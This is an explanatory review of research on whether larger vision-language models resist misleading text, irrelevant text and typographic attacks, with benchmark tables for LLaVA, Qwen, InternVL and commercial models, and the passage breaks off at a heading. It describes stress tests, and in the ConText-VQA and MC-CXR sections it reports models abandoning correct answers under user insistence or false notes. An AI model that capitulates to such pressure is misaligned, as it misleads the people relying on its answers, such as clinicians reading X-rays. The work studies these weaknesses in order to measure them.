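# Do larger multimodal models resist misleading inputs better? The evidence on size, architecture and training

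## How multimodal models combine inputs, and how resistance to misleading input is measured

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of input (text, images, sound, video) and answers in text. People use these models to read documents, operate web pages and help with medical diagnosis, and in all of these uses, the inputs can conflict. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) give a simple example in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. A photograph shows a clear blue sky, the text beside it describes the sky as overcast and grey, and the model is asked what colour the sky is. If the model answers with one colour, it contradicts one of its inputs.

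When one of the inputs is false or irrelevant to the question, a larger model may resist it better than a smaller one, or resistance may depend on the model's architecture and training data. If size is enough, the problem should shrink as models grow. Otherwise, developers will have to work on it directly.

### From an image and a question to an answer

Most current models that handle images have the same three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a connector passes them to a language backbone (an ordinary large language model), which reads them with the question and writes the answer. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this design in the technical reports of all the models they tested. *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes the same pipeline in older systems such as Flamingo, BLIP-2 and the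 LLaVA family.

*Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the process in equations, which can be applied to the sky photograph. The encoder E turns the image into N vectors, V = E(image) = [v₁, …, v_N]. These are the visual tokens, and each corresponds roughly to one patch of the picture. LLaVA (2024), a project that releases open multimodal models, lists 576 vectors for a picture of 336 by 336 pixels in a post on its design experiments, and five times as many when the model also receives four enlarged crops. With the crops, the sky photograph would produce 2,880 vectors, compared with perhaps twenty for a one-sentence passage about the weather.

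The backbone cannot use these vectors directly because they have the wrong length. The connector f converts them, Z = f(V), into vectors of the length that the backbone uses for words. The connector may be a single linear layer, a small two-layer network, or a Q-Former, a module that uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output. With a Q-Former, the backbone receives the same number of vectors however detailed the picture is.

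The model also converts the words of the passage and the question into vectors, and joins all the vectors into one sequence. The backbone processes the sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The distribution is softmax(W·h), where h is the backbone's internal state at the last position in the sequence and W is a matrix that converts this state into one score per token. The distribution includes both "blue" and "grey", and their relative probabilities determine which the model is more likely to answer. The model adds a token to the answer and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

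After the connector processes the image, the picture and the passage are parts of one sequence. The basic design has no separate component that compares the two or rates one as more trustworthy. Any rule the model applies when they conflict must therefore be in its learned weights, most of which belong to the backbone.

Developers vary this scheme. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) names cross-attention as the main alternative to a projection. It uses extra layers to give the backbone access to the image vectors without placing them in the text sequence. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model with a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the backbone. Sound enters in much the same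 way as images. The model in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) has an audio encoder beside the vision encoder, and both feed one language model.

### Where the parameters sit

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts, and the count of them is what people usually mean by a model's size. In a multimodal model the count covers all the parts together. LLaVA (2024), in its release post for the LLaVA-NeXT models, breaks the total down (the shares in the last column follow from its figures):

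| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Language backbone | Backbone's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 303.5 million | 21 million | 6.74 billion | 95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 303.5 million | 31.5 million | 13 billion | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 303.5 million | 58.7 million | 34.39 billion | 99% |

All three sizes of LLaVA-NeXT use the same encoder, but the larger models have larger backbones. The 7B and 13B versions in the table use Vicuna, while the 34B version uses Nous-Hermes-2-Yi, which was pretrained separately. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this family to test whether size protects against misleading text, so a difference between the 34B model and the smaller ones could come from pretraining rather than size.

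The InternVL2 family is even harder to interpret. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), from the developers of InternVL, lists the same small encoder of 0.3 billion parameters for the 1B, 2B, 4B and 8B models, but four different language models. According to a table in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2024), the 26B, 40B and 76B models have a much bigger encoder, of about 5.5 billion parameters, and each again has a different language model. Moving from the 8B model to the 26B model therefore makes the encoder about eighteen times larger and the language model about three times larger. If the 26B model proved harder to mislead, we could not tell from that comparison alone which change was responsible.

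Some model families make it easier to compare sizes because their components vary less from one model to the next. LLaVA-OneVision, which *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* lists in a separate table, uses one type of encoder with Qwen2 backbones of 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL is nearly as consistent. All its models use Qwen3 backbones, but the encoder has 300 million parameters in the 2B and 4B models and 400 million in the larger ones.

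Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the parameter count. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A model's total parameters are all those it stores, while its active parameters are those used to process any one token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active for each token, and a flagship with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The largest version of Qwen3-VL uses the flagship as its backbone, and Qwen3-VL also comes in a 32B version without experts, in which every parameter is active. The largest version has about seven times as many total parameters as the 32B version but fewer active ones, so a claim that resistance grows with size has to specify whether size means total or active parameters.

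### Size, architecture and training

Architecture covers how the model's parts work and connect. It includes the types of encoder and connector, how image vectors reach the backbone, and whether the model has experts. Training covers everything that sets the parameter values, including the data, the order of the stages, and which parts to update at each stage.

Models of similar size can be trained very differently. The LLaVA developers first trained only LLaVA-NeXT's connector, on 558,000 samples, and then the full model on 760,000 more. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens and then all the parts on roughly two trillion more, followed by fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. Because LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B are almost the same size but were trained so differently, a difference in how easily text misleads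 them would be almost no evidence about the effect of size and little evidence about the effect of architecture.

The best evidence that size helps would come from a model family in which one part grows while the data, the training recipe and the other parts stay the same, and accuracy under misleading input rises with each increase in size. That accuracy should also rise faster than accuracy on ordinary questions. Otherwise the larger model is just better at the task and still loses the same proportion of its accuracy when the input is misleading. To test architecture, researchers would keep the backbone and the data fixed and change the connector, or the route by which the image enters the model. Training is the easiest of the three to isolate, because researchers can train a single model further on different data and measure it again, and the number of parameters cannot explain the change.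 If a small model with the right training resists misleading input better than a larger model from the same family without that training, size is not necessary for resistance, though it may still help.

The LLaVA design experiments come close to this standard, but they measure performance on ordinary questions, not resistance to misleading input. With backbones from one family, Qwen-1.5, the average score over a set of benchmarks rose at every step, from 52.8 at 0.5 billion parameters to 76.0 at 110 billion. Larger encoders brought no such gain. The average was 64.4 with an encoder of 8 billion parameters and 66.4 with one of 0.4 billion. But the encoders also differed in training data and image resolution, and LLaVA attributes the encoder results more to those differences than to size. The experiments are a reason to vary the encoder and the backbone separately, but they are not yet evidence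 about resistance, because a model can improve on ordinary questions and remain just as easy to mislead.

### Kinds of misleading input

Deng and colleagues count text as misleading only if someone could answer the question from the text alone and would get it wrong. In one of their examples, the image shows a pizza, the question asks which green vegetable is on it, and the right answer is pepper. The misleading text describes broccoli florets on the pizza instead. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a true and a false description for each question, with similar sentence structure so that style would not reveal the false one. The true descriptions serve as a control, because a model that ignored all text would look perfectly resistant if tested only on false text, but would be useless for any task in which the text matters.

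Irrelevant text has nothing to do with the question or the image. For the same pizza example, Deng and colleagues added a Wikipedia passage about a Kentucky lawyer's education. The passage doesn't suggest any answer about vegetables, so if the model does worse, distraction is the likely cause. The two kinds of text test different things, so a model could handle one well and the other badly.

Misleading words can also appear in the image, as when someone photographs a blue sky behind a placard with the words "grey sky". Researchers call this a typographic attack. The words reach the backbone through the vision encoder, so the attack can work only if the encoder detects them. A better encoder might make the model more vulnerable, because it detects the words more reliably.

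A soundtrack can conflict with a video, for example when traffic noise plays over a film of an empty beach. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of mismatched sound and video, adds a background sound to some clips, cutting or looping it to fit. The added sound plays at 0.5 to 0.6 of full volume, under voices at full volume. Neither of the conflicting inputs is text, so a general tendency to favor text over images would not determine which one a model follows.

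The last kind of misleading input contains no false statement. An attacker computes pixel changes too small for a person to notice, often by following the model's gradients, until the model makes an error. Deng and colleagues rightly treat this line of research as separate from their own. Resistance to a false sentence may have little to do with resistance to computed noise, so evidence about one should not be used as evidence about the other.

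### Three measures

Deng and colleagues put each question to a model with the image alone, with the text alone, and with both. They keep the cases in which the first two answers differ, and check which of them the model repeats when it has both inputs. Let T be the number of cases in which it repeats the text answer and I the number in which it repeats the image answer. Then

text preference ratio = T / (T + I)

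Zhang and colleagues report the complementary figure,

vision ratio = I / (I + T)

but they arrive at I and T differently. Their benchmark has 2,000 conflict cases with labelled answers, and every question offers two options. They ask each question twice with the options in reverse order and discard the case if the model changes its answer. They also selected cases so easy that every model scores above 95% with either input alone. An inability to read the image can therefore hardly explain an answer that follows the text.

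The third measure needs a correct answer:

normalized accuracy = accuracy with the added text / accuracy without it

A value of 1 means that the text did no net harm, and a value above 1 that the model did better with it.

For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 conflict cases, following the text in 60, the image in 30, and neither in 10. Its text preference ratio is 60 / (60 + 30), or about 67%, and its vision ratio is 30 / 90, or about 33%. Both ratios exclude the 10 cases in which it followed neither. If the image is truthful in all 100 cases and the model answered 80 of them correctly without the text, then its 30 correct answers with the text give a normalized accuracy of 30 / 80, or 37.5%.

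A second model that follows the text in 6 cases, the image in 3 and neither in 91 has the same text preference ratio, but its normalized accuracy, from the same starting point of 80, is below 4%. Real models show milder versions of this gap, so a low text preference ratio does not prove that a model resists misleading text. Deng and colleagues found that on questions about everyday photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B followed misleading text in 29% of the counted cases but kept only 59% of its accuracy.

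Deng and colleagues select conflict cases using each model's own answers to each input alone, so a small and a large model can be scored on different subsets of the questions. Normalized accuracy avoids this problem because it counts every question for every model, but it doesn't show a model's starting accuracy. A model that falls from 40% to 36% and one that falls from 90% to 81% both score 0.9.

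### Preference and error

Barua and colleagues deliberately mark neither answer in the sky example as correct. The photograph might date from yesterday and the passage from this morning. In that case "grey" is a good answer, and a model that gives it has shown a preference without making a mistake. Because there is no correct answer, they can compute only the two ratios, not accuracy.

Deng and colleagues instead count the original answer to the image question as correct, and their prompt warns the model that the text may contain errors. A model that repeats a false description has therefore made an error, but the same tendency to follow text leads to the right answer when the description is true. A model should follow the text much more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and a single preference ratio can't show whether it does.

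Zhang and colleagues report that the vision ratio rises with size in all five model families they compared. This probably means that the larger models resist false text better, but it doesn't show that they resist false images. A model that always sided with the image would have a vision ratio of 100%, and anyone could mislead it with a doctored photograph. The ratio also doesn't show why a model follows the text. The model may have a general bias towards text, or that particular passage may have been the stronger evidence. Barua and colleagues distinguish between these two causes in their analysis.

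A model's preference for text or images can change with the task. *Which Source Wins* (2026) tested six open-weight models on conflicting text and images, with one of the two degraded. On arithmetic problems, five of the six shifted away from degraded text more strongly than from degraded images. On questions about charts, all six did the opposite. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same reversal. A ratio measured on one task may well not hold on another, so comparing a small model with a large one means little unless both answered the same questions.

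## Misleading and irrelevant text beside an image: small and large models of the same family

Deng and colleagues tested six open models (LLaVA-NeXT at 7B, 13B and 34B, Phi3.5, Molmo-7B-D and Qwen2-VL-7B) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku). The 5,500 questions cover four tasks, with 1,000 questions about everyday photographs (from the VQAv2 dataset), 1,000 about documents (DocVQA), 1,000 mathematics problems with figures (MathVista) and 2,500 in which the model must name the brand that a webpage belongs to. Each question appears three times, with a true text, a misleading one and an irrelevant one, which makes 16,500 test cases.

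They first tested the models with the text but without the image. On the photograph questions, three of the models answered 84 to 90% correctly from the true text and 16 to 19% from the misleading text. A model that ignored the image and relied on the misleading text would therefore get more than 80% of these questions wrong.

### LLaVA-NeXT at three sizes

The table gives the results with misleading text on three of the tasks. The normalized accuracies follow from the two accuracy columns.

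| Task | Size | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with misleading text | Normalized accuracy | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 36% | 85.5% |
| Photographs | 13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 46% | 74.4% |
| Photographs | 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 52% | 67.6% |
| Documents | 7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 19% | 87.8% |
| Documents | 13B | 57.7% | 11.0% | 19% | 86.8% |
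| Documents | 34B | 64.0% | 15.1% | 24% | 82.7% |
| Mathematics | 7B | 35.8% | 19.7% | 55% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 13B | 36.2% | 20.6% | 57% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics | 34B | 34.0% | 21.7% | 64% | 67.6% |

On photographs, the larger models do better on every measure. Accuracy with misleading text rises by 14 points from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy without it rises by less than 4, so general improvement at the task doesn't explain the whole gain. Even so, the 34B model loses almost half its accuracy on photographs when the text is misleading, and three quarters on documents.

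The 34B model has a different language backbone from the other two, so the step up to it in each series changes more than size. The step from 7B to 13B, which nearly doubles the backbone, comes closest to isolating size, and it clearly helped on one task out of three. On photographs, it lowered the text preference ratio by 11 points and raised accuracy with misleading text by 9 points. On documents, accuracy with misleading text rose by one point, or ten questions out of a thousand, and on mathematics it rose by nine questions.

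Deng and colleagues conclude that a larger language model reduces text bias slightly and that the effect levels off. The photograph results fit the slight reduction. The claim that the effect levels off rests on three models from one family, the last with a different backbone, which is too little evidence to show where that happens.

The brand task adds little evidence about model size. The added text is the webpage's HTML with the tags removed, and Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name to mislead the model, as a phishing site might do to avoid detection. Their main results table gives the 7B model 55.3% accuracy and the 13B model 60.0%, but an appendix table gives 62.5% and 34.0% for the same test, so whether the 13B model resists better depends on which table is right. The 34B model scores 53.5% in both tables, but its starting accuracy was much lower (66.3%, against 78.6%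 and 83.0% for the smaller models).

### Telling true text from false

On photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed true text in 86.3% of the counted cases and false text in 85.5%, so it hardly distinguished between them. The 13B model followed true text about as often (86.5%) but false text in only 74.4% of cases. The 34B model followed both less often, at 79.1% for true text and 67.6% for false. Going from 7B to 13B therefore made the model more selective, while going from 13B to 34B made it rely more on the image whether or not the text was right.

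Nothing similar happened on documents, where the 34B model followed true text in 84.6% of cases and false text in 82.7%. The gap was no wider for the smaller models.

One factor that affects which input the model follows is how certain it is of each. Deng and colleagues measured certainty from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model assigns to the n tokens of its own answer:

certainty = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

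They computed certainty separately for the answer from the image alone and the answer from the text alone. When one was high and the other low, models tended to follow the input with the higher certainty. When both were low, models often gave an answer that matched neither. A larger model might therefore follow the image more often just because it reads the image with more certainty.

LLaVA-NeXT doesn't fit this explanation well, at least if accuracy is a rough guide to certainty. From 7B to 34B, accuracy without added text rose by 10 points on documents and by less than 4 on photographs. But the text preference ratio fell by only 5 points on documents, compared with 18 on photographs.

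### Five families on two-option questions

Zhang and colleagues compared more model families. Their benchmark, MC², has 250 conflicts between image and text in each of eight categories, including colours, counting, sports and emotions. In one, a photograph shows zebras, the passage describes two wildebeests on a dry savanna, and the question is which animal is shown. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages, which average 39 words.

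To find cases that every model could read, the researchers filtered them with two weak models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B, and three people checked each case. Even so, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered only 84% of the counting questions from the image alone. The published results with one input at a time don't include LLaVA-NeXT.

The researchers tested 20 open models and GPT-4o-mini. Five of the families include more than one size:

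| Model | Followed the image | Followed the text | Vision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.9% | 77.2% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.4% | 81.3% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.2% | 77.5% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 9.0% | 84.0% | 9.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 22.6% | 67.2% | 25.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.9% | 58.6% | 26.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 27.6% | 64.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2% | 35.4% | 59.6% |
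| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 62.9% | 29.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.4% | 20.0% | 78.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 34.0% | 48.6% | 41.2% |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 51.1% | 30.8% | 62.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.5% | 15.8% | 81.5% |

The vision ratio rises at every step in size, but only Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 come to favour the image, and InternVL3 does so only from 14B upwards. All the LLaVA models favour the text, even at 72B.

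In the LLaVA families, even the rise is doubtful. LLaVA-OneVision-72B followed the false passage more often than the 7B model (64.2% against 58.6%). Its vision ratio is higher because it also followed the image more often. Both shares could rise because the larger model gave fewer inconsistent answers, which the vision ratio leaves out. But with only two options, a model that changes its answer when the options are swapped has chosen the text's option in one of the two orders. If we count each inconsistent case as half a text answer, LLaVA-OneVision follows the text in about 69% of cases at 7B and 68% at 72B. For LLaVA-1.5, the figure is about 83% at both sizes, and for LLaVA-NeXT it rises from 85% at 7B to 88% at 13B.

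By this measure, larger models were no more resistant in LLaVA-OneVision or LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-NeXT improved only at 34B, where the backbone changes. The other two families still improve with size. Qwen2.5-VL goes from about 42% at 7B to 23% at 72B, and InternVL3 from 57% at 9B to 23% at 78B. These two families are the best evidence in MC² that larger models resist misleading text better. However, in InternVL2, an earlier generation, both the encoder and the backbone change between sizes, and if the same is true of InternVL3, part of its improvement may come from those changes.

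Within these averages, results also varied by category. On colour questions, the vision ratio of LLaVA-OneVision fell from 44% at 7B to 26% at 72B. Qwen2.5-VL-72B followed the image on 94% of sports questions but only 50% of emotion questions, where a passage can more plausibly add something that the photograph leaves unclear.

Differences between families are as large as those between sizes. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, the vision ratio ranges from 8.5% for LLaVA-NeXT to 59.6% for Qwen2.5-VL. The latter is 43 points above its predecessor of the same nominal size, Qwen2-VL-7B (16.3%), a gain more than twice as large as that from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the 72B version. A model can therefore shift strongly towards the image without a comparable increase in parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training data and scale, because all the models have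 the same basic architecture. However, a new generation usually changes several things at once, so the comparison between Qwen generations doesn't prove that the data was responsible.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models with higher vision ratios tend to do better on standard tests of visual understanding. Across ten models, the rank correlation between vision ratio and average accuracy on these tests was 0.964. Since larger models tend to be better at most things, this makes it harder to attribute a higher vision ratio to size itself. One exception to the correlation is that LLaVA-NeXT-7B has a lower vision ratio than LLaVA-1.5-7B, although it averages 49.8% on the standard tests and LLaVA-1.5-7B averages only 42.5%.

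### Conflicting results for Qwen2-VL-7B

In the tests by Deng and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B had a text preference ratio of 29.2% on photographs, less than half that of LLaVA-NeXT-34B. This suggests that a small model can resist misleading text better than a large one, but in MC², Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 84% of the counted cases.

The accuracy figures are another reason to doubt Qwen2-VL-7B's low text preference ratio. Molmo-7B-D's ratio on photographs was twice as high, at 59.4%, but it kept 64.5% of its accuracy, while Qwen2-VL-7B kept 59.4%. If Qwen2-VL-7B followed misleading text half as often, it should have kept more of its accuracy than Molmo-7B-D did, unless many of its answers matched neither the image nor the text.

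The scoring method may explain this. Deng and colleagues count an answer as following the text only if it exactly matches the model's answer from the text alone. If a model answers "broccoli florets" from the text alone and "broccoli" when it also has the image, the second answer counts as following neither the text nor the image. Qwen2-VL-7B followed true text in only 13% of the counted cases, yet true text raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 92.8%, removing about half of its errors. It would be surprising for a model to benefit so much from text it rarely followed, which gives some support to this explanation. MC² avoids the problem because the model chooses between two given options. The prompts also differ, and Deng and colleagues' warning about errors may have made Qwen2-VL-7B more cautious.

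Accuracy is the safer measure here because it doesn't depend on how the model words its answer from the text alone. Under misleading text, Qwen2-VL-7B was still more accurate than LLaVA-NeXT-34B on photographs (50.8% against 42.9%) and far more accurate on documents (57.5% against 15.1%). It also kept a larger share of its accuracy on both tasks, but a smaller share on mathematics (52% against 64%). So a much smaller model from another family resisted misleading text better on two of the three tasks, though by less than the text preference ratio suggests.

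### When a user argues with the model

False text can also come from a user who disputes the model's answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, built a benchmark of such disputes, ConText-VQA. They began with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 920 that all 11 models they tested answered correctly, so every model, large or small, starts at 100%.

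For each question, the researchers chose the wrong option that the models were most confident in on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages arguing for that option in four ways, and human annotators checked them. The messages use simple insistence on the wrong answer, a seemingly logical argument that misreads details of the image, a claim of expertise, or emotional language. The model being tested answers the question, receives one of these messages, and answers again.

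Accuracy fell by an average of more than 48.2% after a single message. The open models scored as follows:

| Message | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-1B | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insistence | 20.8% | 81.8% | 38.2% | 71.5% | 75.6% | 31.6% | 75.0% |
| Logical argument | 19.2% | 42.6% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 43.4% |
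| Claimed expertise | 25.6% | 59.1% | 44.7% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Emotional language | 55.6% | 73.9% | 47.1% | 72.7% | 79.1% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| Average | 30.3% | 64.4% | 42.1% | 61.3% | 64.7% | 49.6% | 59.1% |

The average rises with size in all three families, but most of the gain comes among the smallest models. InternVL3 gains 19 points from 1B to 2B and only 3 more from 2B to 8B. The gain is much larger for bare insistence than for the other messages. In LLaVA-OneVision, it comes entirely from insistence. The larger model resists claimed expertise only slightly better and does worse against the other two kinds of message.

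Logical arguments still misled models of every size. All the open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 43 to 45% against them, hardly better than InternVL3-1B and worse than LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. This may be because larger models learn to discount unsupported claims but still have trouble checking a detailed argument against the image.

Resisting a user may also be a different skill from resisting a passage. GPT-4o-mini favoured the image in MC², with a vision ratio of 61%, but in ConText-VQA it kept only 16% of its answers, fewer than any open model. Developers train assistants to accept corrections from users, and in ConText-VQA that training may matter more than how the model combines text and images.

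### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant text barely reduced accuracy on photographs and documents. The table shows each LLaVA-NeXT model's accuracy, from the appendix of Deng and colleagues, first without and then with an irrelevant Wikipedia text. It also shows the share of accuracy each model kept.

| Task | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 79.5% → 79.4% (kept 100%) | 81.0% → 81.3% (100%) | 83.0% → 79.6% (96%) |
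| Documents | 53.6% → 52.4% (98%) | 57.7% → 55.8% (97%) | 64.0% → 62.7% (98%) |
| Mathematics | 35.8% → 28.4% (79%) | 36.2% → 32.6% (90%) | 34.0% → 32.1% (94%) |
| Brands | 78.6% → 16.3% (21%) | 83.0% → 11.7% (14%) | 66.3% → 52.8% (80%) |

Model size affected resistance to irrelevant text differently from resistance to misleading text. On photographs, where size helped most against misleading text, irrelevant text noticeably harmed only the largest model. On documents, size made no difference. Mathematics was the only category in which each larger model kept a greater share of its accuracy.

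Models lost by far the most accuracy on the brand task. The irrelevant text replaced the webpage's own text, and the prompt required a brand name even if the model was unsure. The 13B model did worse than the 7B model, and the 34B model did far better than both. Because the improvement appears only with the new backbone, size may have had little to do with it. Qwen2-VL-7B kept 78% of its accuracy on this task, about as much as LLaVA-NeXT-34B, while Phi3.5 kept 19%. All four commercial models kept at least 97%, including the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku.

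Deng and colleagues found that models followed irrelevant text more often when it matched the question more closely. They used a standard keyword search to find the passages that best matched each question, none of which concerned the image. With the best-matching passage, Molmo-7B-D followed the text in more than 10% of the counted cases. This matters for systems that add document search results to the prompt, because they select the irrelevant passages that distract most.

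### Changing the prompt or the training at a fixed size

The order of the inputs can change how often a model follows the text. Deng and colleagues tested Phi3.5 with the text and image in both orders. It followed the text more often when the text came first, whether the text was true, misleading or irrelevant. They suggest that this bias towards earlier input comes from the language backbone. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if the inputs come in the same order.

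Instructing models to focus on the image instead of the text had a modest effect in their tests. It lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference ratio from 16.8% to 14.2%. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text from 28.7% to 34.3% on photographs but had no effect on documents.

Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to answer from the image helped some much more than others. In LLaVA-NeXT, the instruction raised the vision ratio from 8.5% to 18% at 7B, from 9.7% to 22% at 13B, and from 25% to 69% at 34B. In InternVL3, it raised the ratio from 41% to 86% at 9B and from 55% to 95% at 14B. The 34B LLaVA-NeXT model usually followed the false text without the instruction, but mostly answered from the image with it. Its different backbone may again be the reason, since better instruction-following can come from pretraining as well as from size.

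Fine-tuning changed resistance far more than size did. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 samples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The samples were split equally among five types: text-only, ordinary image questions, and image questions with true, misleading or irrelevant text. On photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, whereas LLaVA-NeXT-34B reached only 42.9% without this training. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy without added text fell from 79.5% to 77.5%.

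The photograph test is the most favourable case because the training questions came from the same dataset, though from different samples. The improvement carried over well to documents, where LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score with misleading text rose from 10.0% to 42.8%. On mathematics, its score rose only from 19.7% to 23.5%, which suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to simple questions about images.

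The training also made the model less likely to use true text. On documents, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with true text fell from 90.8% to 75.5%. But the model became more selective on photographs, where it followed true text in 60% of the counted cases and false text in 20%. Before the training, it had followed both at nearly the same rate. Without the text-only samples, the model could start rejecting text of every kind. Deng and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that text bias may come from training on far more text than multimodal data.

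Zhang and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to change through fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on data containing conflicts between text and image, to shift each model away from the input it originally favoured. The more conflicts the data contained, the further the models shifted. With the same data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B shifted further than the 3B version, and the researchers take this to mean that larger language models adapt more readily.

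This could increase or reduce resistance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally favoured the image, so the training pushed it towards the text, and the larger model learned more readily to follow a false passage. If the result holds beyond this one pair of sizes, a larger model should benefit more from good training data and be harmed more by bad data, but size alone would not make it resistant.

Zhang and colleagues also shifted models towards the image without any training. They gave a model the same cases twice, once with an instruction to answer from the text and once with an instruction to answer from the image. They then averaged the difference between its internal states:

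u = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ,text − xᵢ,image)

Here xᵢ,text and xᵢ,image are the internal states at one chosen layer, taken at the last token of case i under the two instructions, and N is the number of cases. Adding a scaled copy of u while the model writes its answer pushes the model towards the text, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the image. With this method, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the image in 48.1% of all MC² cases, compared with 15.3% originally and 32.3% with an instruction alone. The method failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which responded too weakly to the instructions for the researchers to find a useful direction.

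### Commercial and newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but each sells a cheaper version that is probably smaller. In the photograph test by Deng and colleagues, the cheaper versions were much easier to mislead. GPT-4o kept 90% of its accuracy and GPT-4o mini kept 74%. Claude Sonnet kept all of its accuracy and Claude Haiku kept 51%. The disputes in ConText-VQA showed the same pattern on average. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 27%, while GPT-4o kept 70% and GPT-4o-mini kept 16%.

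These pairs are consistent with an effect of size, but the versions may also differ in training. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, kept only 26% of its answers against bare insistence, though it kept between 79.6% and 87.4% against the other three kinds of message. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 82% against bare insistence. If size protected models in general, a leading commercial model should not do so much worse than an open 7B model against the simplest kind of pressure.

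All these commercial models date from 2024 and 2025. A brief search found no published test of the largest commercial models of 2026 on misleading text beside an image, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have the problem. *Which Source Wins* included two commercial models from 2026, but it tested how they respond when one of two conflicting inputs is degraded and did not compare sizes.

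The most recent results come from *MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark that tests ten models with misleading material beside the scan. When the material was a false preliminary note, the models changed an average of 78.1% of the answers they had got right from the X-ray alone. Of the changed answers, 85.3% matched what the note implied. For Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model than any in the size comparisons above, this share was 93.0%, so its errors came mostly from following the note rather than from general confusion.

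In *MC-CXR*, 74.6% of the answers that changed with misleading text, across all kinds of such text, moved to the answer the text supported. With misleading visual material, the share was 17.6%, and it was lower than the share for text in all ten models. Misleading images could still change the models' answers, but rarely to the answer the images supported.

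## Misleading words inside an image: encoder size and language model size

When a photograph shows a clock beside a sticky note with the word "taxi" on it, many models identify the object as a taxi. Resistance to this kind of typographic attack could depend on the size of the encoder, the size of the language model, or the training of either. The example comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which tested encoders alone and full multimodal models on the same photographs.

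The tested encoders are contrastive, meaning that an image encoder and a text encoder train together until matching pictures and captions have similar vectors. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. The pair can classify a picture without a language model. The image encoder turns the picture into one vector, and the text encoder does the same for each label, such as "a photo of a clock" or "a photo of a taxi". The chosen label is the one whose vector points in the direction most similar to the picture's. In the example from *SCAM*, "clock" gets 12.4% and "taxi" gets 87.6%.

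### How encoders learn to read

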